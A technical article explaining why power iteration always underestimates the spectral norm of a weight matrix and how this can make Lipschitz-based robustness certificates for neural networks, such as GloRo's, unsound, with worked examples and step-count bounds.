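# Why power iteration can give unsound upper bounds on spectral norms when certifying neural network robustness

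## How does a robustness certificate depend on the spectral norms of the weight matrices?

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a statement that no change to a particular input, up to a given size, can change the class the network assigns to it. A common way to compute that size is to divide the winning class's lead over its rivals by a bound on how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input. The result is a radius within which the assigned class cannot change. The bound usually comes from the spectral norms of the network's weight matrices, which measure how far each matrix can stretch a vector. Many programs estimate these norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, producing estimates that approach the true norm from below. An underestimate makes the bound too small and the radius too large, so the certificate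 may be false.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Biggio and colleagues published attacks on support vector machines and neural networks in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers soon after, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the networks discussed here. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images altered using publicly available models that also mislead closed commercial ones. Given a picture of a woman and its altered copy, Claude Opus 4.6 responded emphatically that the two showed different people.

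Most defences against adversarial inputs are shown to work against known attacks and then fail against better ones. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every change within the radius, including changes that no attack has tried. It guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same within that radius, so if the network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate means it will also be wrong about nearby images.

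The radius in these certificates is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Researchers usually scale pixels from 0 to 1 and test at a few customary radii. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, these are 0.3 and 1.58. A change of size 1.58 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift all 784 pixels by about 0.056. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 36/255, or about 0.141. Spread evenly over a photograph, a change of that size shifts each value by less than one step of the 255-step brightness scale.

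### How far a matrix can stretch a vector

A matrix W sends the vectors of length 1, which form a sphere, to an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one). The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values of W. The largest of them, σ1, is the spectral norm, and it is the most by which W can stretch any vector:

‖Wv‖ ≤ σ1(W) · ‖v‖ for every v, with equality in at least one direction.

The double bars stand for Euclidean length. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has singular values 3 and 1, so its spectral norm is 3, although it stretches most vectors by a smaller factor.

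The Lipschitz constant extends the same idea to nonlinear functions. It is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Any number at least as large as L is a Lipschitz bound. A layer that multiplies by W and adds a bias has a Lipschitz constant of exactly σ1(W), because the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

Convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) across an image, are also linear, so the same holds for them. The relevant matrix is the large one that represents the whole sliding operation. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved that the spectral norm of the kernel alone, reshaped into a matrix, is never larger than the norm of the full operation and can be smaller. Using the reshaped kernel without a correction factor can therefore underestimate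 the norm, even before power iteration introduces any error.

### From layers to a certified radius

The derivation is short, and Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) set it out in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* for networks that alternate weight matrices with the activation function ReLU. Take two inputs x and x′. After the first matrix the distance between them is at most σ1(W1) · ‖x − x′‖. ReLU then replaces every negative number by zero, which never moves two numbers further apart. No coordinate difference grows, so the distance as a whole does not grow either, and ReLU contributes a factor of 1. (Most common activation functions allow the same factor. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list GELU, at about 1.13, among the exceptions.)

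The next matrix can multiply whatever distance remains by at most its own spectral norm, and so on through the network. For a network with n matrices, the distance between the two vectors that reach the last matrix is therefore at most

P · ‖x − x′‖, where P = σ1(W1) · σ1(W2) · … · σ1(Wn−1).

Multiplying spectral norms in this way gives the product bound. It is often far above the true Lipschitz constant, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. The bound is attractive because it takes little compute. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so no known method stays feasible as networks grow.

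The last matrix gets different treatment, because the certificate concerns differences between scores and not the scores themselves. Each class has its own row in that matrix, and its score is the dot product of the row with the incoming vector (plus a bias, which again cancels). The margin of the predicted class j over a rival i is the score of j minus the score of i, so it depends on the incoming vector only through the difference of two rows, wj − wi. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margin can change by at most the length of that difference times the change in the incoming vector. Put together, the margin over i changes by at most Lij · ‖x − x′‖, where

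Lij = ‖wj − wi‖ · P.

The certifier runs the network once on x, reads off the margins, and certifies x at radius ε if, for every rival i,

margin over i > ε · Lij.

If all these inequalities hold, no other class's score can reach the predicted class's score within distance ε of the input. Any radius below the smallest of the ratios margin/Lij is therefore certified. Tsuzuku and colleagues gave this version in 2018, along with a coarser one that divides the margin by √2 times a Lipschitz bound for the entire network. The √2 allows for one score falling while another rises. The version with row differences never gives a smaller radius, because the difference between two rows of the last matrix has length at most √2 times that matrix's spectral norm.

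In a network small enough to check by hand, let the first matrix be the one above, which triples the first coordinate and keeps the second. After ReLU, let the score of class A be the first coordinate and the score of class B the second. The input (1, 1) has scores 3 and 1, so the network predicts A with a margin of 2. The rows of the last matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference has length √2. The bound is 3√2, about 4.24, so the certified radius is 2/4.24, or about 0.47. The nearest input at which B ties with A is (0.4, 1.2), at a distance of about 0.63. This is farther than the certified radius, so the certificate is correct.

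Suppose a program computes the spectral norm of the first matrix as 2 instead of 3. The bound shrinks to 2.83 and the radius grows to 0.71. The circle of this radius contains inputs just beyond (0.4, 1.2), which the network assigns to B, so the certificate is false.

### GloRo

A large margin certifies only a small radius if the Lipschitz bound is also large, and in ordinary networks the bound is very large. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The standard network's margin was 10.2 at the photograph but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. Useful certificates therefore require training that keeps the bound small relative to the margins.

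The best-known way of doing this is GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) and whose certifier Tobler and colleagues later examined for flaws. GloRo gives the network one extra output, ⊥, which means "not certified". In the tighter of its two variants, the value of ⊥ is the highest score that any rival class could reach if it gained the full ε · Lij on the winner. If the winning class still scores higher than ⊥, the margin check has succeeded for every rival, and the network returns the class with the certificate. Otherwise, it returns ⊥.

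The network can then be trained with a standard loss function. Because ⊥ is never the correct label for a training image, the loss penalises the network both for predicting the wrong class and for predicting the right class without enough margin. The value of ⊥ depends on the spectral norms, so gradient descent reduces them where they prevent certification.

Before GloRo, researchers doubted that certification could work with a single bound for all inputs. Weng and colleagues had reported in 2018 that such global bounds could not certify any useful radius on ordinary networks, and a local bound, valid only near one input, can be much smaller. Leino and colleagues proved that if local bounds suffice to certify a finite set of points for one classifier, then another classifier gives the same answers on those points and can be certified there with one global bound. The theorem does not guarantee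 that training will find that classifier, as they acknowledge, so the case for using global bounds in practice depends on their experiments.

Their measure of success is verified robust accuracy, or VRA: the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the certifier also certifies at the chosen radius. Networks with ordinary training had a VRA of zero in all four of the settings below. GloRo's results were these:

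| Test set | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | VRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

The guarantee lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network classified 85.7% of unaltered images correctly, but GloRo certifies inputs quickly. The norms depend only on the weights, so a user computes them once, after training, and each certificate then requires only the forward pass that produces the prediction. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. Randomized smoothing, a rival method that takes a majority vote over a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of each input, took more than ten hours.

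GloRo estimates the spectral norms with power iteration. During training, it runs only a few steps per update, starting from the previous update's vector. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that this may not yield an upper bound, but consider it harmless as long as the final certificates use a true upper bound computed after training. They are right about training, where a poor estimate can at worst produce a worse network. For the final computation, they say to run power iteration "to convergence". This leaves open when the iteration has converged, and whether a value that approaches the norm from below can ever be the true upper bound they require.

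### Which errors matter

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) calls a certifier sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and vacuous if it certifies nothing. An unsound certifier can certify an input whose predicted class changes within the certified radius.

If the estimate of a spectral norm is too large, Lij is too large and the margin check is harder to pass. Some robust inputs lose their certificates and the VRA drops, but every remaining certificate is true. A large enough overestimate leaves no inputs certified, which is easy to notice. If the estimate is too small, the check is easier to pass. Halving the estimate for one hidden layer doubles every certified radius. The VRA goes up, so the mistake looks like an improvement. Some or all of the certificates may still be true because the product bound has slack, but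 the derivation no longer guarantees any of them.

With a sound certifier, VRA is a lower limit on the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because an attack can miss a change that would have worked. *LiST* describes the two figures as bracketing the truth, and the table above presents them that way. If the norms used are too small, VRA is no longer guaranteed to be a lower limit. An attack can prove a certificate false by finding an adversarial example inside the certified radius, but a failed attack doesn't show that the certificate is correct.

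### The method in 2026

Certificates of this kind remain one of the two leading approaches for input changes measured by Euclidean distance. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the state of the art. Smoothing works with almost any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and evaluations typically accept an error rate of about 0.1%. It may also need as many as 100,000 noisy samples for one input.

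For years, critics of Lipschitz networks complained mainly that they stayed small and did badly on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to compare image classifiers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained Lipschitz image classifiers with one and two billion parameters. The larger size reached a VRA of 41.2% on ImageNet at radius 36/255. A separately trained network of the same size reached 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. The attention layers in a standard transformer have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

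LipNeXt's optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector and have a spectral norm of 1, up to rounding. LipNeXt therefore does not estimate spectral norms. LiResNet, the earlier network with the 14.2% figure, uses power iteration to estimate the Lipschitz constant of each block during training, so the quality of the estimate matters, as it does for GloRo.

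## Why does power iteration never give more than the true spectral norm?

Luo and colleagues trace power iteration to a 1929 paper by von Mises and Pollaczek-Geiringer, and call it the standard way to estimate the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer. Classical algorithms for exact singular values take time proportional to the cube of a matrix's width. Power iteration only multiplies vectors by the matrix, and each multiplication takes time proportional to the square of the width, so it is much faster if a few multiplications are enough.

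It works as follows:

1. Choose a start vector v, usually at random, and rescale it to length 1.
2. Replace v by WᵀWv and rescale the result to length 1. Do this k times.
3. Report ‖Wv‖ as the estimate of σ1.

Multiplying by W lengthens some components of v more than others. Multiplying by the transpose Wᵀ then brings the result back into the space where v started, so the process can repeat. The component that W stretches most grows fastest, and after enough steps v usually points almost entirely along it. Rescaling doesn't change the direction of v, but without it the numbers would soon overflow or shrink to zero.

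The estimate cannot exceed σ1, and the proof takes two lines:

‖Wv‖ ≤ σ1 · ‖v‖, because σ1 is the most that W can stretch any vector.

‖v‖ = 1, so ‖Wv‖ ≤ σ1.

The proof holds for any v, whether it is the random start vector or the vector after a thousand steps. Running the method from ten start vectors and keeping the largest result gives a better estimate, but it is still at most σ1.

Many programs use the version that Luo and colleagues describe, which keeps two unit vectors, u on the output side and v on the input side, and reports uᵀWv. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this number is at most ‖Wv‖, so the same limit applies. (Rounding can push a computed value above σ1 in its last digits, but nobody can count on that.)

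### The estimate after k steps

The size of the error depends on the start vector. Every matrix W has a set of perpendicular unit vectors r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, its singular directions, such that W stretches rᵢ by exactly σᵢ and the stretched vectors are again perpendicular. Write the start vector in terms of them:

v = t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + … + tₙrₙ, with t₁² + t₂² + … + tₙ² = 1.

The number t₁ is the overlap, the component of the start vector along the direction that W stretches most. (If several directions share the largest singular value, the overlap is the length of v's component in the space they span.)

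Multiplying by WᵀW multiplies the component along rᵢ by σᵢ². After k steps, leaving out the rescaling, that component is tᵢσᵢ^(2k), and the squared length of the vector is the sum of tᵢ²σᵢ^(4k). One more multiplication by W adds a factor σᵢ to each component, which makes the squared length the sum of tᵢ²σᵢ^(4k+2). Rescaling amounts to dividing the second sum by the first, so the estimate sₖ after k steps satisfies

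sₖ² = Σ tᵢ²σᵢ^(4k+2) / Σ tᵢ²σᵢ^(4k).

O'Leary, Stewart and Vandergraft (1979), in *Estimating the Largest Eigenvalue of a Positive Definite Matrix*, give a version of this formula for a matrix A whose eigenvalues are all positive. Setting A = WᵀW, whose eigenvalues are the squares of W's singular values, turns their version into the one above.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the squared singular values, in which σᵢ² has weight tᵢ²σᵢ^(4k). An average cannot exceed its largest term, which proves again that the estimate cannot exceed σ1. Each further step multiplies the weight of direction i by σᵢ⁴. This increases the relative weight of the directions that W stretches most, so the average never falls. If the overlap is not zero, the weight of σ1² eventually becomes much larger than the others, and the estimate approaches σ1.

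Subtracting the formula from σ1² gives the exact shortfall:

σ1² − sₖ² = Σ tᵢ²σᵢ^(4k)(σ1² − σᵢ²) / Σ tᵢ²σᵢ^(4k).

No term in this sum is negative, so a single positive term puts the estimate below σ1. A term is positive whenever the start vector has any component along a direction with a smaller, non-zero singular value, and a random start vector practically always does. The terms shrink relative to the leading weight by a factor of at least (σ1/σ2)⁴ per step, so the error may be tiny, but in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero.

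If the overlap is zero, the terms for r₁ vanish from both sums, leaving the formula for a matrix without that direction. The estimate then rises towards the largest singular value whose singular vector overlaps with the start vector.

### A matrix with singular values 2 and 1

Take W = diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second. Its spectral norm is 2. WᵀW multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and keeps the second, so one can follow the iteration by hand. With the start vector (0.1, 0.995), which has an overlap of 0.1, the results are:

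| Step k | Vector v | Estimate ‖Wv‖ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.100, 0.995) | 1.01 |
| 1 | (0.373, 0.928) | 1.19 |
| 2 | (0.849, 0.528) | 1.78 |
| 3 | (0.988, 0.154) | 1.98 |

At step 4 the estimate is 1.999. Stopping after one step, as programs often do during training, would give an estimate 40% too small.

The start vector (0, 1) has zero overlap with the top direction. WᵀW sends (0, 1) to itself, so every step returns the same vector and the estimate stays at 1. Tobler and colleagues say they could not use power iteration in a certifier whose correctness a computer would check, partly because a start vector perpendicular to the top direction may never lead to the right value.

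On a real computer, even if v starts with no overlap with the top direction, rounding errors usually give it a small component there, around 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, which the iteration then amplifies. If each step multiplies this component by 4 relative to the rest, as it does here, it takes about 27 steps to become as large as the rest. In the diagonal example, however, rounding never creates the component, because 4 times an exact zero is still zero.

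A random start vector has zero overlap with probability zero. Zhou and Li (2011), in *Bounding the spectrum of large Hermitian matrices*, consider this enough to dismiss the case in practice. But the overlap can still be very small, which looks almost the same as zero overlap in the early iterations.

### Why a check for convergence does not help

Leino and colleagues advised running power iteration "to convergence" before issuing certificates. A program normally tests for convergence by checking whether the estimate has stopped changing. O'Leary and colleagues describe a rule that stops once the squared estimate changes by less than a chosen fraction from one step to the next. With the fraction set to 10%, a program that starts from (0.1, 0.995) stops at step 4 with a good estimate, 1.999. If it starts from (0, 1), it stops at step 1 with an estimate of 1, and a smaller fraction would not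 help because the estimate never changes.

A stricter check uses the residual, which is the length of WᵀWv − s²v, where s is the current estimate. It measures how far v is from being an eigenvector of WᵀW. For the start vector (0, 1), the residual is zero even though the estimate is half the true norm.

The residual does guarantee something. Let cᵢ be the component of the current v along rᵢ. The square of the residual is then

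Σ cᵢ²(σᵢ² − s²)²,

a weighted average of the squared distances between s² and the eigenvalues of WᵀW. At least one of those distances is no larger than the residual. A small residual therefore shows that some eigenvalue lies close to s². It gives no information about which eigenvalue that is, and there may be much larger ones. In the example, s² = 1 is an eigenvalue, but 4 is the one that the certificate needs.

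An overlap of one in a million is more deceptive, because the method does succeed in the end. The table shows the estimate and the residual for W = diag(2, 1) at selected steps:

| Step k | Estimate | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.000003 |
| 3 | 1.0000 | 0.0002 |
| 6 | 1.0000 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 1.006 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 11 | 1.96 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 1.997 | 0.18 |
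| 20 | 2.0000 | 0.000003 |

The estimate stays within 0.01% of 1 through step 6, then climbs to 2 in about six steps. The squared estimate changes so little at first that a program would stop at step 1 even with a tolerance of one part in ten billion. The residual is as small at the start, when the estimate is half the true value, as at step 20, when the estimate is correct to many digits.

The residual in this table grows at first, which is a warning sign because it should shrink, but in three dimensions the trend can look normal even when the estimate is far too low. Let W = diag(2, 1, 0.5), and let the start vector have an overlap of 10⁻⁶ with the top singular vector and equal components along the other two directions. The first five estimates are 0.791, 0.978, 0.9985, 0.9999 and 0.99999. Their distance from 1 soon shrinks about sixteenfold per step, just as it would if power iteration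 were converging correctly to a norm of 1. The estimate passes 1.1 only at step 9 and reaches 1.98 at step 11.

Numerical analysts call this misconvergence. The iteration settles near an eigenvalue that is not the largest and stays there long enough to satisfy a stopping rule. *On estimating the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm* (Parlett, Simon and Stringer, 1982) discusses it for the Lanczos algorithm, a faster relative of power iteration. O'Leary and colleagues had already pointed out that a "pathologically small" overlap delays convergence, and that one can do little about it except start at random and rely on such an overlap being unlikely. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to approximate an eigenvalue with little computation.

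No check that uses only the vectors from the iteration can remove the problem. Starting from (0, 1), a program computes the same numbers for diag(2, 1), diag(1, 1) and diag(1000, 1), although their spectral norms are 2, 1 and 1000. For larger matrices, a similar construction works with any start vector. Suppose that, after the program has finished, q is a unit vector perpendicular to every vector it multiplied by W, and p is a unit vector perpendicular to every vector it multiplied by Wᵀ. Both exist if the program did fewer multiplications by W than W has columns, and fewer by Wᵀ than W has rows. Replacing W with W + c·pqᵀ then changes none of the products the program computed, so its estimate, its residual and its decision to stop stay the same, but the true norm grows without limit as c increases.

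An upper bound therefore requires either information about the whole matrix or an assumption about the start vector. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which multiplies the matrix by its transpose and has no start vector. Choosing the start vector at random makes a large error improbable for a matrix fixed beforehand, but doesn't rule one out.

### Lanczos and convolutions

Power iteration discards each vector once it has computed the next. The Lanczos algorithm uses the same multiplications but searches the whole space spanned by v, WᵀWv, (WᵀW)²v and so on for the unit vector that W stretches most. That space includes the vector that power iteration reaches, so the Lanczos estimate is at least as good, and often far better. But the estimate is still the amount that W stretches one particular unit vector, so the two-line proof applies to it too. This is why Zhou and Li record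 the Lanczos value as a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue.

They also tried to turn the Lanczos value into an upper bound, for use in simulations of electrons in molecules and solids, by adding the length of a residual vector. They proved that, ignoring rounding errors, the sum is an upper bound if the Lanczos value is closer to the largest eigenvalue than to any other. They concede that nobody can check this condition in practice, because the eigenvalues are unknown. The sum was an upper bound in all their tests, including those on matrices with ten million rows, but a sharper variant was sometimes too low.

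The condition fails in the example with an overlap of 10⁻⁶. After one Lanczos step the value is 1 and the residual is 0.000003, so the supposed upper bound on σ1² is 1.000003, but the correct value is 4. A second step would give the exact answer here, because two vectors span the whole plane, and Zhou and Li warn against using fewer than four steps. Their evidence supports using the corrected Lanczos value in physics, where nobody picks a matrix to make it fail. But a certifier has to be right for every set of weights, and good test results don't guarantee that.

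Lanczos also depends on its start vector. Zhou and Li note that it fails if the start vector has zero overlap with the top eigenvector, and a small overlap can slow convergence. In *How to make the Lanczos algorithm converge slowly*, Scott (1979) constructed a "perverse starting vector" that delays convergence as long as possible, and examined why such slow convergence never occurs in practice.

For convolutional layers, programs can run power iteration without building the large matrix W. Applying the convolution to an image computes Wv, and applying the transposed convolution to the result computes WᵀWv. These multiplications use the layer's true operation, including its treatment of the image borders, so they avoid the error that comes from reshaping the kernel into a smaller matrix and taking that matrix's norm. Any remaining error still makes the estimate too low. *Efficient Bound of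 Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) classifies the approach as precise but slow and without an upper-bound guarantee, and warns that power iteration "can provide a harmful lower bound". The paper still uses 100 iterations of it to obtain reference values for its comparison of methods.

Power iteration can also make a sound formula give an invalid bound. Delattre and colleagues describe a method by Singla and colleagues that bounds a convolution's norm using the smallest of four other norms, each belonging to a smaller matrix made from the kernel. The result is an upper bound if the four norms are exact. But the method computes them by power iteration, and underestimating the smallest one can make the result lower than the layer's true norm.

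### How an estimate came to be called a bound

The proof that power iteration never overestimates the spectral norm is elementary, yet Tobler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, "perhaps surprisingly", the method does not guarantee soundness. The surprise comes partly from how textbooks and surveys state convergence. Luo and colleagues, for instance, give the error as |σ1 − σ̂1|, where σ̂1 is the estimate, and say how fast it shrinks with the number of steps. Because the absolute value removes the sign, a reader learns that the estimate gets close to the norm, but not that it never exceeds it.

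In most applications, it doesn't matter whether the estimate is above or below the true norm. For example, rescaling weight matrices to stabilise the training of image generators requires only an approximate norm, and a 1% error does equal harm in either direction. People who certify robustness adopted the same routine, but for their purpose only an overestimate is safe.

The word "bound" added to the confusion. The product bound is a true upper bound when the spectral norms are exact, but not necessarily when they come from power iteration, though it is natural to keep calling it one. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) describes earlier researchers as using the power method "to compute an upper bound" on the global Lipschitz constant. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) goes further and says that power iteration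 gives an "upper-bound estimate" of each layer's spectral norm, when it is actually a lower bound. The drawback it mentions is that the bound for the whole network may be loose.

Some researchers chose power iteration because they wanted to avoid values that were too high. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduces a layer that computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

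where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. With the exact norm, this layer never moves two inputs further apart. The paper considers several upper bounds for ‖W‖ and rejects them, on the grounds that a loose one makes the layer contract its inputs too much and limits what the network can learn. It settles on power iteration because the method converges to the largest singular value at a geometric rate. (The paper also says that computing the spectral norm is NP-hard. This is true of some other matrix norms, but not of this one.)

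Loose upper bounds reduce accuracy, but underestimating the norm breaks the guarantee the layer is meant to provide. If W is diag(2, 1) and the program estimates ‖W‖ as 1 instead of 2, the layer can move two inputs seven times as far apart.

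## How large can the underestimate be after a given number of steps?

After k steps, the error depends on the start vector and on how the largest singular values are spaced. When the gap, the relative difference between σ1 and σ2, is small, the vector v may take a very long time to line up with the top singular direction. Textbooks usually warn about this slow convergence, but a certificate uses only the value ‖Wv‖, which can be accurate long before v is.

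### The vector and the value

If σ1 and σ2 are equal, W stretches every combination of the two top directions by the same amount, so the iteration has no single direction to find. The vector still settles, but on a combination that depends on where it started (Del Corso, 1995, *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power Method with a Random Start*). The value is right for any such combination. A repeated top value even speeds up the estimate, according to *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020).

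A small gap can be almost as harmless. In a *COMPSCI 514* lecture on slow convergence, Musco (2026) uses a matrix whose largest eigenvalues are 1, 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8. If these are the only eigenvalues of WᵀW and the start vector has equal components in all four directions, the vector is still more than 40 degrees from the top direction after 13 steps, because the second component has shrunk by only 12% relative to the first. Yet the estimate of the top eigenvalue is 0.992, less than 1% too low, because the vector is mostly a mixture of the top two directions, which W stretches by nearly the same amount. By Musco's rule, shrinking the second component to 1% of its original size relative to the first would take about 460 steps.

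The underestimate also becomes small within a few steps when the gap between σ1 and the other singular values is large. If σ1 is twice as large as each of 65,535 other singular values, and the start vector has equal components along all the singular vectors, the estimate is 46% too low after three steps but only 0.15% too low after six.

Matrices are hard for power iteration when one singular value is slightly above many others. The gap is large enough to matter but small enough that the iteration takes many steps to separate the largest value from the rest.

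### One value slightly above the rest

In *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?*, Prach (2025) worked out how slow this case can be. Many networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 use power iteration to keep their layers within that limit, so Prach asked how many steps the advice to run it "to convergence" requires.

His example uses a d × d diagonal matrix in place of WᵀW, with one eigenvalue of 1 and d − 1 eigenvalues of 1 − δ, for a small δ. Every coordinate of the start vector is 1/√d. Its overlap with the top eigenvector is therefore about what a random start vector would have, and much larger than the one-in-a-million overlaps that delay convergence in easier matrices.

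After k steps, let R be the squared length of the vector along the d − 1 lower directions, divided by its squared length along the top one. R begins at d − 1, and each step multiplies it by (1 − δ)². The estimate sₖ therefore satisfies

sₖ² = 1 − δ · R/(1 + R), where R = (d − 1)(1 − δ)^(2k).

The estimate stays close to 1 − δ while R is large and rises only when R falls to about 1. With d = 65,536 and δ = 0.1, the estimated norm is 0.949 both at the start and after 20 steps, 0.952 after 40, 0.968 after 50 and 0.991 after 60. A program that stops when the estimate stops changing would stop at the first step, with a norm 5% too low.

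The next table gives the result after 50 steps for several values of δ, again with d = 65,536. The middle column is the share of the vector's squared length along the top direction, which measures convergence.

| δ | Share along the top direction | Shortfall in the estimated norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | over 99.99% | 0.0001% |
| 0.15 | 99.4% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 3.2% |
| 0.085 | 9.9% | 3.9% |
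| 0.05 | 0.26% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 0.5% |

As δ shrinks, the vector gets steadily less accurate, but the error in the norm peaks near δ = 0.085 and then falls. The estimate is at least 1 − δ, so it can't be far off when δ is tiny.

To turn the formula into a number of steps, suppose that the relative error in the eigenvalue must be at most ε. Prach chose δ slightly larger than ε, namely ε/0.9, so that the estimate starts just outside the tolerance. The iteration then has to remove only a tenth of the initial error, but with so small a δ even this is slow. The error is acceptable once R/(1 + R) is at most 0.9, which means that R must fall from d − 1 to 9. Since log(1 − δ) is close to −δ for small δ, this requires about

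k ≥ (9/(20ε)) · log((d − 1)/9)

steps, where log is the natural logarithm. At d = 65,536, an error of 1% takes 400 steps and an error of 0.1% takes 4,000. The dimension matters much less than the tolerance. For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, an error of 1% still takes 200 steps, although the dimension is 84 times smaller.

The formula gives errors in the eigenvalues of WᵀW, although Prach describes them as errors in the Lipschitz constant. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the square root of the largest eigenvalue, so if the eigenvalue estimate is 2% too low, the norm estimate is only about 1% too low. Reaching the same relative error in the norm therefore takes about half as many steps, or 200 instead of 400 in the larger example.

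### Errors over many layers

The product bound multiplies the norms, so it multiplies their errors too. These errors don't cancel, because every estimate is too low. If a network has 27 layers and each norm is 1% too low, the product is 0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.76 of its correct value, so the certified radius is 31% too large. If each norm is 10% too low, the radius is about 17 times its correct value.

For the radius to be at most 1% too large, each of the 27 norms must be within about 0.037% of the truth, which is why Prach's step counts for whole networks are so high. He takes the 27 layers and a dimension of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, from an earlier comparison of Lipschitz networks, where early convolutional layers have roughly that dimension. To keep the network's relative error below ε, each layer's error may be at most log(1/(1 − ε))/27. With this limit, the formula for one layer gives more than 10,000 steps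 per layer for a network error of 1% and more than 1,000 for an error of 10%.

These figures also refer to eigenvalues. For the product of the norms, they fall by half to about 5,400 and 510, still far above the 100 iterations that Delattre and colleagues used to obtain reference values. Prach says that many current methods use far fewer steps than his figures, often with no stated reason, and that some published results may therefore overstate robustness.

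Prach checked the calculation by simulating power iteration on 27 layers of dimension 2¹⁶, using the same diagonal matrices but random start vectors. He chose one value of δ to make an error of 10% hard to reach and another to make 1% hard. Reaching those errors took about 1,000 steps and more than 10,000 steps respectively, as the formula predicts. The slow convergence therefore does not depend on starting from a vector with equal components. But the simulation used no trained weights, and every layer had the difficult spacing. Prach suspects that training encourages this spacing, but he reports no measurements of it.

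Using the dimension of the early layers for all 27 makes little difference, since the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the dimension. Assuming that all 27 layers are equally hard matters much more. If only three layers had such a spacing and the other 24 had large gaps, reaching a given error in the product would take about one-ninth as many steps.

### The most the error can be

Prach also proved a limit in the other direction, which applies to every matrix. Let t be the overlap between the start vector and the top direction, with t² at most 1/2. After k steps, the relative error in the top eigenvalue is at most

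(1 + log(1/t² − 1))/(2k).

The gap does not appear in this formula. To see why it isn't needed, scale the matrix so that the top eigenvalue is 1, and consider a direction with a smaller eigenvalue λ. After k steps, its contribution to the error is proportional to

λ^(2k) · (1 − λ).

The first factor is how much of the direction remains, and the second is how far its eigenvalue λ is below the largest one. The product is small when λ is close to 1, because the direction hardly lowers the estimate even though much of it remains. It is also small when λ is well below 1, because the iteration has almost removed the direction. The product is largest at λ = 2k/(2k + 1), where it is about 0.18/k, and this limit holds however the eigenvalues are spaced.

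This argument alone gives a poor limit, because the total must still be divided by t², and for d = 65,536 a typical t² is 1/65,536. Prach improves it by counting only directions with eigenvalues below 1 − ε, where ε is the acceptable error. The other directions cannot push the estimate below 1 − ε. The squared components along the counted directions are multiplied by at most (1 − ε)^(2k), or roughly e^(−2kε). The number of steps needed for this exponential to offset 1/t² therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/t².

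With t² = 1/65,536, the limit on the underestimate after k steps is about 6/k. For a 27-layer network whose eigenvalue product must be within 1%, this limit guarantees that about 16,000 steps per layer are enough, while the difficult matrix needs about 10,750. The number of steps required in the worst case at this overlap is therefore known to within a factor of about 1.5.

Much of this was known in 1979. O'Leary and colleagues asked which eigenvalues make the estimate as low as possible after k steps. By differentiating the formula for the estimate, they found that all eigenvalues except the top one should be equal and slightly below it, which is the shape of Prach's matrix. Let ρ be the lowest possible ratio of the estimated eigenvalue to the true one. It solves

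ρ + c · τ² · ρ^(2k+1)/(2k + 1) = 1,

where τ² = 1/t² − 1 and c = (2k/(2k + 1))^(2k), which is close to 0.37 for all but the smallest k. They also derived an approximate rule for the number of steps, with log τ² − 1 where Prach's limit has log τ² + 1. Prach's proof replaces a factor of 1/e by e at one point, which is valid but costs the difference.

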